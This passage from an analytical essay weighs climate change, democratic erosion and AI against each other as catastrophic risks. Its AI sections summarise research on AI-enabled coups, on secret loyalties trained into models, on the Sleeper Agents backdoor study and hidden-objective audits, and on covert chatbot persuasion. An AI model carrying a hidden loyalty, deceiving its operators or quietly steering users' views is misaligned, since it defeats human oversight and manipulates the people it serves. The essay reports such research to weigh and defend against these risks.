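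The World Bank's *Groundswell* project estimated in 2021 that between 44 million and 216 million people in six regions could move within their own countries by 2050 because of slow changes such as failing water supplies and crops. Much of that range depends on how governments handle development as well as emissions, so it's a poor measure of the effect of warming alone.

None of this comes close to a global catastrophe, which the 2022 forecasting tournament defined as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. That would mean about 160 million extra deaths a year, roughly 650 times the World Health Organization's figure. Steadily worsening heat and malaria are very unlikely to kill that many people. It would probably take a breakdown of the food supply, a major war or both, and researchers know much less about how societies break down than about how heat kills people.

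### Building an estimate of extreme warming

Ord divides the problem into three steps: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will produce, and how much damage the warming will do.

Growth in greenhouse gas emissions has slowed, but emissions haven't clearly peaked. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP put 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair.

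The second step depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. With no feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warm air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds change too, so the true value is higher and much harder to work out. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so

eventual warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

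where *S* is climate sensitivity, *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is the level before industry.

The carbon dioxide concentration is uncertain even if we know the emissions, because warmer soils, forests and permafrost may absorb less carbon or release more. *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* shows that if these carbon feedbacks are at the high end of published estimates, a middling emissions path produces the concentrations that modellers had expected from the next path up, about 670 parts per million in 2100 instead of 540. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, this raises eventual warming from carbon dioxide from 2.8°C to 3.8°C. With a sensitivity of 4°C, it raises it from 3.8°C to 5.0°C. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so these are not forecasts for 2100, but they show how strong carbon feedbacks and high climate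 sensitivity can together increase warming even if human emissions are no higher.

Warming could also push parts of the climate system past tipping points, thresholds beyond which they keep changing by themselves. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, put the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. The melting would take at least 1,000 years, and probably nearer 10,000. They thought the Atlantic current that carries heat north would most likely collapse at about 4°C, though 1.4°C might be enough, and the collapse could take only decades. It would cool the planet slightly on average and Europe a great deal. Tipping points matter mostly because they can make damage sudden or irreversible at temperatures that look moderate. It would be a mistake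 to allow for them by adding a few degrees to a projection, since they don't all make the world hotter.

### How hot it could still get

Climate Action Tracker projected in November 2026 that current policies will lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Its 2025 projection was 2.6°C, and it attributes the rise mostly to better data, not to new policies. Other groups' estimates are fairly close. Hausfather (2025), in *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming*, collected that year's central estimates, which ran from 2.4 to 2.9°C.

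Warming has an even chance of exceeding a central estimate. Climate Action Tracker (2024), which also had a median of 2.7°C, gave a 33% chance of at least 3.0°C and a 10% chance of at least 3.6°C. Even if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 but do nothing further, Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* shows a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more.

Those probabilities assume a particular emissions path, and that assumption may also be wrong. In a survey that Hausfather cites, 58% of IPCC report authors saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100. They evidently had less confidence in climate policy than the projections imply. If the world split into hostile blocs, countries might subsidise their own coal and repeal climate laws. Most models also end in 2100, but emissions may continue after that.

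The worst case has nonetheless become milder. For years, many frightening studies relied on a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100. Climate modellers have now dropped it as "implausible", according to *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026). *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements that will feed into the next IPCC assessment. The highest assumes that governments roll back their climate policies (Carbon Brief, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). It reaches 3.3°C in 2100, down from 4.6°C in the previous set, according to IntelliNews' *climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026).

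WCRP, which coordinates the modelling, warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that the new top scenario could still bring more than 4°C of warming by 2100 if the climate responds strongly. IntelliNews reports a one-in-four chance of 4°C by 2150 under the scenario that continues today's policies.

| Estimate | What governments do | Middle estimate for 2100 | Hotter possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
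| Climate Action Tracker | Keep current policies | 2.7°C | 3.4°C at the top of the range |
| Climate Action Tracker | Meet only their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 10% chance of 3.5°C or more |
| Hausfather, reviewing other studies | Keep current policies | 2.7°C | 3.7°C, allowing for uncertain emissions and climate response |
| IntelliNews, on the new top scenario | Roll policies back | 3.3°C | More than 4°C possible |

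People also disagree about how much of the improvement is real. RCP8.5's designers placed it near the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy, but many researchers treated it as business as usual. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares today's path with the average of those futures and finds that policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C. The cut would be 1.7°C if measured from RCP8.5.

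Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised the old scenario, fears that it will return under another name. In *Fool Us Once* (Pielke Jr., 2026), he objects to an article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells that called the new scenarios "forecasts". He is right about the word, since the modellers say that scenarios are not predictions. But the remaining chance of 4°C comes mainly from uncertainty about the climate's response, which retiring a scenario doesn't reduce, and it would remain without an imaginary coal boom.

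### Whether warming could end civilisation

In his 2020 book, Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from climate change. That estimate relied heavily on the chance of extreme warming, and his 2024 update explains why he thinks that chance has fallen. Emissions are now heading between the lower two of the four paths commonly used when he wrote the book. The IPCC's range at that time also left about a one in six chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C. Its latest assessment gives a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

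Both reasons concern the first two of his three steps. Readers replied that the outlook on the third had worsened. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects severe damage, by roughly a degree for some kinds of harm. He accepted that this looked like a serious change for the worse, and that "mixed" might be a better summary of the news on climate. Others questioned how far to trust the IPCC's diagram, because the IPCC may not define "high" risk the same way in each report, and because the diagram leaves out much of what people could do to adapt.

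The objection is stronger for ordinary harm than for existential risk. If the same damage is now expected at about one degree less warming, that could cancel the whole 0.7°C improvement from policy and technology, and people in 2100 might be no safer than we thought ten years ago. But the IPCC's diagram covers harms such as coral loss, extreme weather and unequal suffering. It doesn't estimate how much warming would destroy civilisation, so it gives little reason to raise the estimated chance of that again.

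Suppose that all the existential risk from climate change comes from the hottest tenth of outcomes under current policies, or 3.6°C and above. Ord's original estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then require a 1 in 100 chance that such warming permanently ruins civilisation. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be 1 in 100,000. Climate models can help estimate how likely such warming is, but nobody has a good way to calculate the chance that it would permanently ruin civilisation.

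There are good reasons to think the risk of human extinction from climate change is small. People already farm and build cities in climates from the Persian Gulf to Siberia, and they would have decades to move and change crops as the planet warms. The IPCC sees virtually no chance that people could set off a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus. *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality in a runaway global warming scenario* (Richards, Gauch and Allwood, 2023) estimates about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100, which would still leave a couple of billion survivors. It also assumes 8 to 12°C of warming, far beyond any current projection, and keeps the world's cropland fixed while the climate changes.

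However, an existential catastrophe could happen even if humanity survives. Civilisation might fall back to a pre-industrial level and stay there, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal. This is more believable than extinction, though it requires both a worldwide collapse and a permanent failure to recover.

### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected these worst cases. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and want researchers to study how warming might cause one. They point out that IPCC reports discuss warming of 3°C or more much less than its likelihood justifies. Lower levels of warming get more attention partly because governments set targets of 1.5 and 2°C.

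The paper's main point is that temperature is a poor guide to danger. A society can cope with a failed harvest, a hurricane or a border war, but perhaps not with all three in the same year. Warming could therefore cause disaster through a chain of failures that no single study covers. It could also leave people too weak to recover from something else, such as a pandemic. In the paper's example of the pressure heat might create, two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

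That example is now less plausible because it assumes high population growth and an emissions path that Hausfather thinks today's policies largely rule out unless governments reverse them. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) had already complained in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers had studied extreme futures too much, because so many used RCP8.5.

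Kemp and colleagues answered that using a high emissions scenario is not the same as studying a catastrophe. This seems right, because a study can assume 4.5°C of warming and estimate only the change in maize yields, without examining whether exporters would close their borders or governments would fall. Climate research can therefore overuse implausible emissions scenarios and still include too few studies of social collapse.

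*Climate Endgame* gives no probability that its chains of failure will happen, so it can't show that climate change is a larger existential risk than AI, or even that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. It does make a good case that low estimates of the risk rest on little research. The superforecasters who considered extinction from climate change in 2022 mostly gave very low probabilities, but they had hardly any studies of collapse to draw on.

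### War, migration and food

Even if climate change seldom destroys civilisations directly, it might make other disasters more likely. On present evidence, its link to war is real but modest. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 experts who had often disagreed in print for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. The experts thought climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. All of them considered poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more important than climate. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4°C.

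Syria's civil war shows how hard it is to tell whether climate change contributed to a particular war. A severe drought hit the country before the uprising of 2011, and some researchers argued that warming had worsened the drought, which drove farmers into crowded cities where unrest grew. Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, found that far fewer people had moved because of the drought than this explanation required, and little evidence that those who moved had helped start the uprising.

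Civil wars also differ from the wars feared as an existential risk, which would involve nuclear-armed states, for example if India and Pakistan fought over shared rivers. There are too few wars between nuclear powers to measure how climate affects their frequency. Migration is a weak link between climate change and such wars for a similar reason, since most people displaced by drought or flooding stay in their own country, and many of the poorest can't afford to leave at all.

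Food is the more worrying connection, because a shock can spread quickly through trade. Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, estimate that each degree of warming cuts the world's food production by about 120 calories per person per day, even after farmers adjust. Another 1.4°C would cut it by nearly 170 calories, or about 6% of what people eat. Spread over 75 years, that loss would raise food prices and worsen poverty. The greater danger is that heatwaves could ruin harvests in several major exporting regions at once. In 2010, a heatwave cut Russia's wheat crop and the government banned exports, which helped push up bread prices in countries that depended on imports. If several exporters banned exports in the same year, importers could run short even though the world still had enough grain.

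A risk factor can matter even if its effect is small. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10. If climate change raised that risk by a hundredth, for example by making rival governments less willing to cooperate on safety, it would add 1 in 1,000, which equals his estimate for the direct risk from climate change. Raising his estimate for nuclear war by a tenth would add only 1 in 10,000. The possible effect on AI risk is a reason to take climate change seriously even if AI is the greater danger, but nobody has shown that warming affects AI policy in this way.

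### Ecological loss

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million species face extinction, many within decades. It ranked changes in land and sea use as the main cause, followed by hunting, fishing and logging, with climate change third.

Scientists at the Potsdam Institute and elsewhere use nine "planetary boundaries" to judge how far people have pushed the Earth beyond the fairly stable conditions in which farming and cities developed. The boundaries include climate, biodiversity, fresh water, fertiliser pollution and the ozone layer. The institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025* finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine. A boundary marks where the risk begins to rise, so crossing one doesn't mean that the system has collapsed or is about to. For some, such as fertiliser pollution, most of the harm is regional.

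Ecological loss and warming make each other worse in the Amazon. Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5°C of warming combined with deforestation could turn much of the forest into something like savannah, which would release carbon and reduce rainfall over farmland. Losing the forest would be a disaster for South America and for a large share of the world's species, and extinction, unlike lost income, is permanent. But no study shows a likely route from there to the end of civilisation, and people get most of their calories from a few crops that they can grow without wild ecosystems nearby.

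### How AI changes the picture

AI adds to emissions through the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency (*Energy and AI*, 2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected their use to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Generating the electricity they used released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.3% of all greenhouse gas emissions. The local effect can be much larger. In Ireland, data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity. A utility does real damage if it keeps an old coal plant open to supply data centres, but stopping AI's growth would barely change the temperature in 2100.

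The possible benefits are larger and less certain. The agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, but said such wide use is not guaranteed. More capable AI might find better batteries or cheaper ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C by 2100 requires removing about 320 billion tonnes, or more than four billion a year on average, and UNEP doubts that removal can reach that scale.

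Even with new inventions, people still have to get permission for power lines and replace millions of boilers, and AI won't make a government give up its coal mines. Forecasters in 2022 were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture, but solar and wind have repeatedly beaten even the most optimistic predictions, as the summary on Desdemona Despair notes. Cheap, factory-made solar panels spread quickly without superhuman AI. If AI helps most with technologies like these, the gains could be quick.

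Some people who expect advanced AI within a decade think climate work should concentrate on disasters that could strike in the next 20 years, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a system of North Atlantic currents that affects Europe's climate. Cutting emissions now mostly reduces warming after the middle of the century. By then, they argue, AI will either have made clean energy and carbon removal cheap or have done so much harm that the temperature hardly matters. They would therefore put adaptation, such as storing grain or preparing cities for heat, ahead of slow measures to cut emissions.

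The argument is sound, but its strength depends on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who gives advanced AI an even chance of making today's emissions cuts irrelevant should still count those cuts at half their value. Waiting also does harm if the AI comes late or can't remove the emissions. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A single donor who switches from solar policy to grain stores risks only a tiny part of that, but a government that stops cutting emissions because it expects AI to clean up later risks much more.

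## Judging the threat from democratic erosion

Democratic erosion is harder to measure than global warming because no instrument can record how free a country is. Researchers have to rely on the judgment of people who know the country well, and some political scientists suspect that these judgments have become more pessimistic than the facts justify. Even if they have, there are three separate reasons to rank democratic erosion highly: it harms the people who live through it, it may leave governments less able to deal with other dangers, and it could end in a tyranny that nobody can remove. AI matters most to the third reason, because it could replace the people whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far.

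### How democratic the world is

V-Dem's main index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections with the limits on rulers between elections, such as independent courts and a parliament that investigates the government. Usually at least five experts answer each question about a country, such as how hard its government tries to censor the press, and a statistical model combines their answers. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The average country's score has fallen 10% since its peak in 2012. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30% since 2003.

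V-Dem cut the United States' democracy score from 0.75 to 0.57 for 2025, the steepest fall of any country that year and about three times the next-largest, though the uncertainty range for the new score runs from 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year fall, and the biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. Most of the American decline was in free expression and limits on the president. Nord and colleagues find that the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in a year, while the score for elections held steady. But experts rate elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 elections score still reflects the 2024 vote.

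For *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), analysts at Freedom House, an American group that campaigns for democracy, gave each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. During 2025, scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, the 20th year in a row with more falls than rises. The United States lost only 3 points out of 100, which left it at 81 and still rated Free, whereas V-Dem cut the country's score by almost a quarter.

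The share of people living in Free countries has dropped from 46% to 21% in two decades, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*. India's downgrade to Partly Free in 2020 accounts for roughly 18 of those 25 percentage points. Both this figure and V-Dem's figure for people living under autocracy depend heavily on how a single country is classified.

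### Whether the experts have become too gloomy

Experts who keep reading that democracy is dying may give their own country a lower score for conduct they would have overlooked in 2000. If most experts did this, the world's average score would fall even if governments were behaving no differently. Sceptics therefore prefer facts that need little judgement. If rulers had been rigging the system more, one would expect them to win more often, but in data that run to about 2020, ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Leaders weren't evading term limits any more often either.

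Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues took a middle position in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They trained a computer model on the years before 2000 to predict each index from 26 easily observed facts, such as vote shares and changes of government. They then used it to predict the scores for later years, so that any growing pessimism among experts in those years would not affect the predictions. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell by 0.037 from its 2012 peak to 2022. The predicted score peaked in 2017 and fell by only 0.011.

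Freedom House's scores did worse on this test. Their average fell between 2005 and 2022, while the predicted average rose. Weitzel and colleagues point out that Freedom House reworded some of its questions and took on many more analysts around 2006, just when its scores began to fall. The 20 consecutive years of decline it reports are therefore weaker evidence of democratic erosion than they seem.

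Observable facts can also miss democratic erosion, because a government can fill the courts with loyal judges and help its friends buy newspapers while still holding elections that it might lose. V-Dem scholars Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues also defend the project's experts in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They explain that experts answer narrow questions with defined options and that the model gives less weight to those whose ratings diverge from their colleagues'. They concede that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once, which is what the sceptics fear.

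V-Dem has tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of their own countries. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of them, chosen at random, were asked to think about world democracy before rating the trend in their own country. They gave slightly lower ratings than the other half (0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the difference could easily be chance. Oddly, thinking about world democracy did make them more pessimistic about their country's restaurants. The democracy result is somewhat reassuring, but a single question is likely to affect experts much less than ten years of news, and most of the comparison group was already pessimistic.

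The world's average level of democracy has probably declined modestly, with large declines in some countries. V-Dem itself notes that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

### The harm it does now

Some of the harm from democratic erosion is clear. In Tanzania, according to Freedom House, the authorities kept opposition candidates out of the 2025 election, and violence against protesters killed at least 1,000 people. El Salvador's parliament abolished presidential term limits, while the government persecuted critical academics and drove journalists into exile. But many of the worst abuses that Freedom House lists happened in Sudan and Myanmar, where armies are fighting civil wars. Those abuses are a reason to prevent coups and wars, and counting them all as harm from elected governments weakening their courts would be misleading.

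The evidence on health modestly favours democracy. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality in 170 countries between 1980 and 2016* (2019), Thomas Bollyky, Tara Templin and colleagues found that life expectancy at age 15, leaving aside HIV, had improved by about 3% on average ten years after a country became democratic, or somewhat under two years. Michael Ross had found little or no benefit for infants and children in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), once he included autocracies with good health records that earlier studies had left out. Neither study shows what happens when democracy weakens. A country that loses its independent courts still has its hospitals, so any damage to health may take years to appear.

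The evidence from famine is stronger. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a working democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and a government facing an election has to respond. China's famine of 1959–61 killed perhaps 30 million people while local officials reported record harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. Critics have found a few smaller food crises in democracies that might count as exceptions. Elections also seem to be better at preventing sudden disasters than slow ones. Sen and Jean Drèze observed that India avoided famine but let more people die of ordinary malnutrition and disease every eight years or so than died in China's famine.

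Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, but they have started many wars with other countries, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Jessica Weeks found in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that autocrats whom a party can remove start no more conflicts than democracies do, while dictators who answer to nobody start more than either. This suggests that democratic erosion raises the risk of war mainly by removing the people who can tell a leader no.

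The expected harm therefore depends on how far erosion goes, and it usually stops well short of dictatorship. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since. Countries rated Partly Free fared worse, with 19 falling to Not Free and nine rising to Free. The same loss of points probably puts more lives at risk in a half-democratic country than in a rich democracy, even though the rich democracy gets more attention.

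### Weaker governments and other dangers

Erosion could also be a risk factor, most plausibly because it stops bad news from reaching the people who need it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease, which turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who found that a government's AI system was deceiving its operators might face the same treatment in a country where officials punish people who embarrass them. Erosion also removes the people who could overrule a leader who ignores a warning. It makes treaties harder to trust too, because other countries learn less about what the government is doing.

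Democracies have a mixed record on climate change. Voters want a stable climate, but they also want cheap petrol. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009) and found that democracies made stronger commitments to climate policy, but it was unclear whether they did better at limiting emissions.

The evidence for AI is even thinner. The leading American companies began their race while V-Dem still rated the United States a liberal democracy, and its elected politicians did little to slow them. An autocrat who took the danger seriously could stop AI development faster than a divided parliament. But if he didn't take it seriously, or wanted the technology for himself, nobody could correct him.

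As with climate change, even a small effect on AI risk would matter. If democratic erosion raised Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI by a twentieth, it would add 1 in 200, five times his original estimate for climate change. Nobody has shown that the effect is that large, or even that erosion always increases the risk. Still, this possibility is a reason to care most about erosion in the few countries that develop advanced AI, and so to treat the decline in the United States as more than a domestic matter.

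### Whether a tyranny could last forever

So far, autocracy has been durable but not permanent. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 71% have remained so. If the same share survived every 20 years, then

0.71⁵ ≈ 0.18

or 18% would still be Not Free after a century without a break, and about 3% after two centuries. The true figures might be higher, because the regimes left at the end would be the hardest to remove. Nord and colleagues also find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, though this leaves out those that never begin, and Zambia shows that a recovery can be fragile.

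In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarian regimes end. Their own subjects seldom overthrow them. More often the dictator dies and a milder successor takes over, as happened after Stalin and Mao, or the elite sees that freer countries are richer and loses faith in the system. Under a world government, the elite would have no freer countries to compare with their own, and better technology for surveillance or life extension could remove the other weaknesses. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

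Advanced AI could solve the problem of succession more completely. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that a ruler could write down his goals and have AI systems pursue them indefinitely. The systems could keep many copies of the goals, compare them to catch errors, and replace their own hardware as it wore out. This argument shows that such a regime might be technically possible, but not that anybody is likely to build one. Ordinary erosion doesn't produce such a regime by itself, since elected strongmen still grow old and fall out with their allies. The case for treating erosion as an existential risk therefore depends heavily on AI.

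### How a few people could seize power with AI

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered parliament, but many were slow to follow orders, and lawmakers voted martial law down that same night. Officials can also resist by leaking information or delaying, and workers can strike. Gradual disempowerment would erode this power to refuse without anyone intending it, but a small group might also remove it on purpose.

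In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could enable a coup. In the simplest route, a government replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better. If those systems obey the head of state, nobody is in a position to refuse an illegal order. The head of state wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

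A second route is a secret loyalty, a hidden goal that makes an AI system serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. The head of an AI company, or a spy inside it, could train such a loyalty into a model that does AI research. The model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the company sells to the army, and none of them would show it until the time came to act on it. Researchers have tested parts of this. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth,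 which could use the model without seeing its inner workings or training data, did not. So outside auditors may need much more access than a customer gets.

A group could also seize power because it has far better AI than anyone else. If AI speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead might briefly have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the government that is supposed to restrain it has much weaker systems. The company's leaders, or a president who controls the company, could use its AI to seize power before others caught up.

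There are good objections. Armies adopt new technology slowly, and generals have good reason to resist a system that would make them unnecessary. Leading AI companies are often only months apart, so an exclusive lead may never last long enough to use. A coup in one country also wouldn't by itself create a world dictatorship, because other nuclear powers would still exist and might threaten war before they let a rival get too far ahead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a small group uses AI to seize a leading country, a 20% chance that it then dominates the world, and a 50% chance that its rule becomes permanent. These invented numbers give a 1% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, and a sceptic about any one step could easily make the result ten times smaller.

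The defences also conflict with other aims. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that none can dominate the others, but this makes it easier for a criminal or a hostile government to steal or misuse one. A single secure government project might lower the risk of an uncontrolled race but would put everything a coup needs in one place. Measures with fewer drawbacks include training military AI to refuse illegal orders, buying it from more than one company, and letting outsiders check models for secret loyalties. No country has yet handed enough of its army to AI for a coup of this kind to work, so there is still time to write such rules before anybody has a strong interest in breaking them.

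### Persuasion instead of force

A ruler who cannot replace voters might use AI to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main test, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

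Debaters who then spent two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI still lost. But when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and slow as theirs, its lead disappeared. Before that, it had been sending 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words every minute and a half. Across all the groups, people who heard more factual claims changed their minds more, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Talking to AI also raised the amount people donated to a children's charity from their own £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

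When the researchers asked the participants about the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore benefit most from using AI just before people vote, provided it could get them to talk to the AI.

That is a large condition, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's own view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation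 at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The chatbot had few openings to make its case. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People whose habits gave it more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their minds no more than the others. They probably saw too little of the argument each time, since the hidden version typically spent 54 words on the subject and the open one 212. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were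 less willing to keep using it.

A real company's chatbot might be more or less persuasive than the one in the study. The researchers picked a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to keep chatting, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and it shifted support among them by one point, overall support would shift by a third of a point, enough to decide only a very close vote.

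AI persuasion looks like a poor way to take over a country in secret, but it could still concentrate influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to the models. On the other hand, cheap advocacy might help small charities and protest groups compete with rich opponents. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could detect a biased chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. That is much easier than searching a model for a secret loyalty, because a chatbot cannot persuade millions of people without showing them its arguments.

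### Part of managing AI, or a task that comes first

Some people conclude that defending democracy is part of managing AI, and they have a good case where the same institution does both jobs. A legislature that can demand documents from an AI company, a court that can stop an illegal use of military AI, and a law that protects employees who report that a model has a secret loyalty would all make an AI-enabled coup harder. This case doesn't extend to everything else that people do for democracy. Fairer electoral boundaries or better local newspapers may be worth having, but they would do little against a hidden goal in a model. They also wouldn't help much if AI systems escaped everyone's control, which could happen even in a healthy democracy.

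Others go further and argue that democracy has to come first, since whoever governs when advanced AI arrives will have a large say in who controls it. A law against misusing AI does little if the president can ignore the courts that enforce it. This reasoning about power is persuasive, but a damaged democracy can take years to repair. The party that had weakened Poland's courts lost power in 2023 after eight years, and the new government has since struggled to undo the damage because presidents allied with that party could veto its laws. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, nobody will have time to repair a damaged democracy first, though they might if it arrives in 2045.

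Preserving a check on power usually takes less time than rebuilding one, so the argument for addressing democratic erosion first is strongest where courts and legislatures still work but are under attack. It is weaker as a plan for the whole world. China is one of the few countries developing advanced AI, and V-Dem rates it among the least democratic, so an agreement with China on AI can't wait until it holds free elections.

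## Deciding how much future people, present harms and uncertainty count

Two people who agree on every probability can still rank the three threats differently. One may care as much about somebody born in the year 3000 as about her neighbour, while the other may think that governments should stop torturing prisoners before anybody worries about people that far in the future. Their rankings depend on whether they count future people, how far they trust uncertain numbers, and whether they think a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of somebody's rights.

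### The case for putting the far future first

Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future are a key moral priority today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version, in which those effects are the most important feature of what we do now. They start with how many people might live. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, the total will be 100 trillion. Settling space or creating conscious digital minds could make the number vastly larger, and the paper's main estimate is a trillion trillion.

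The size of the future is irrelevant if we can't affect it, and the effects of most actions fade or can't be foreseen. But extinction is permanent, and a superintelligent AI that ruled the world, for itself or for a dictator, might never lose power. Making such an outcome slightly less likely helps everyone who would have lived afterwards.

Greaves and MacAskill then compare costs. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of it. Each $100 would then cut the risk by one in a trillion, and with 100 trillion people to come,

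10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴ = 100 lives

They do the same for other dangers:

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 100 trillion people are to come | Lives saved if a trillion trillion are to come |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
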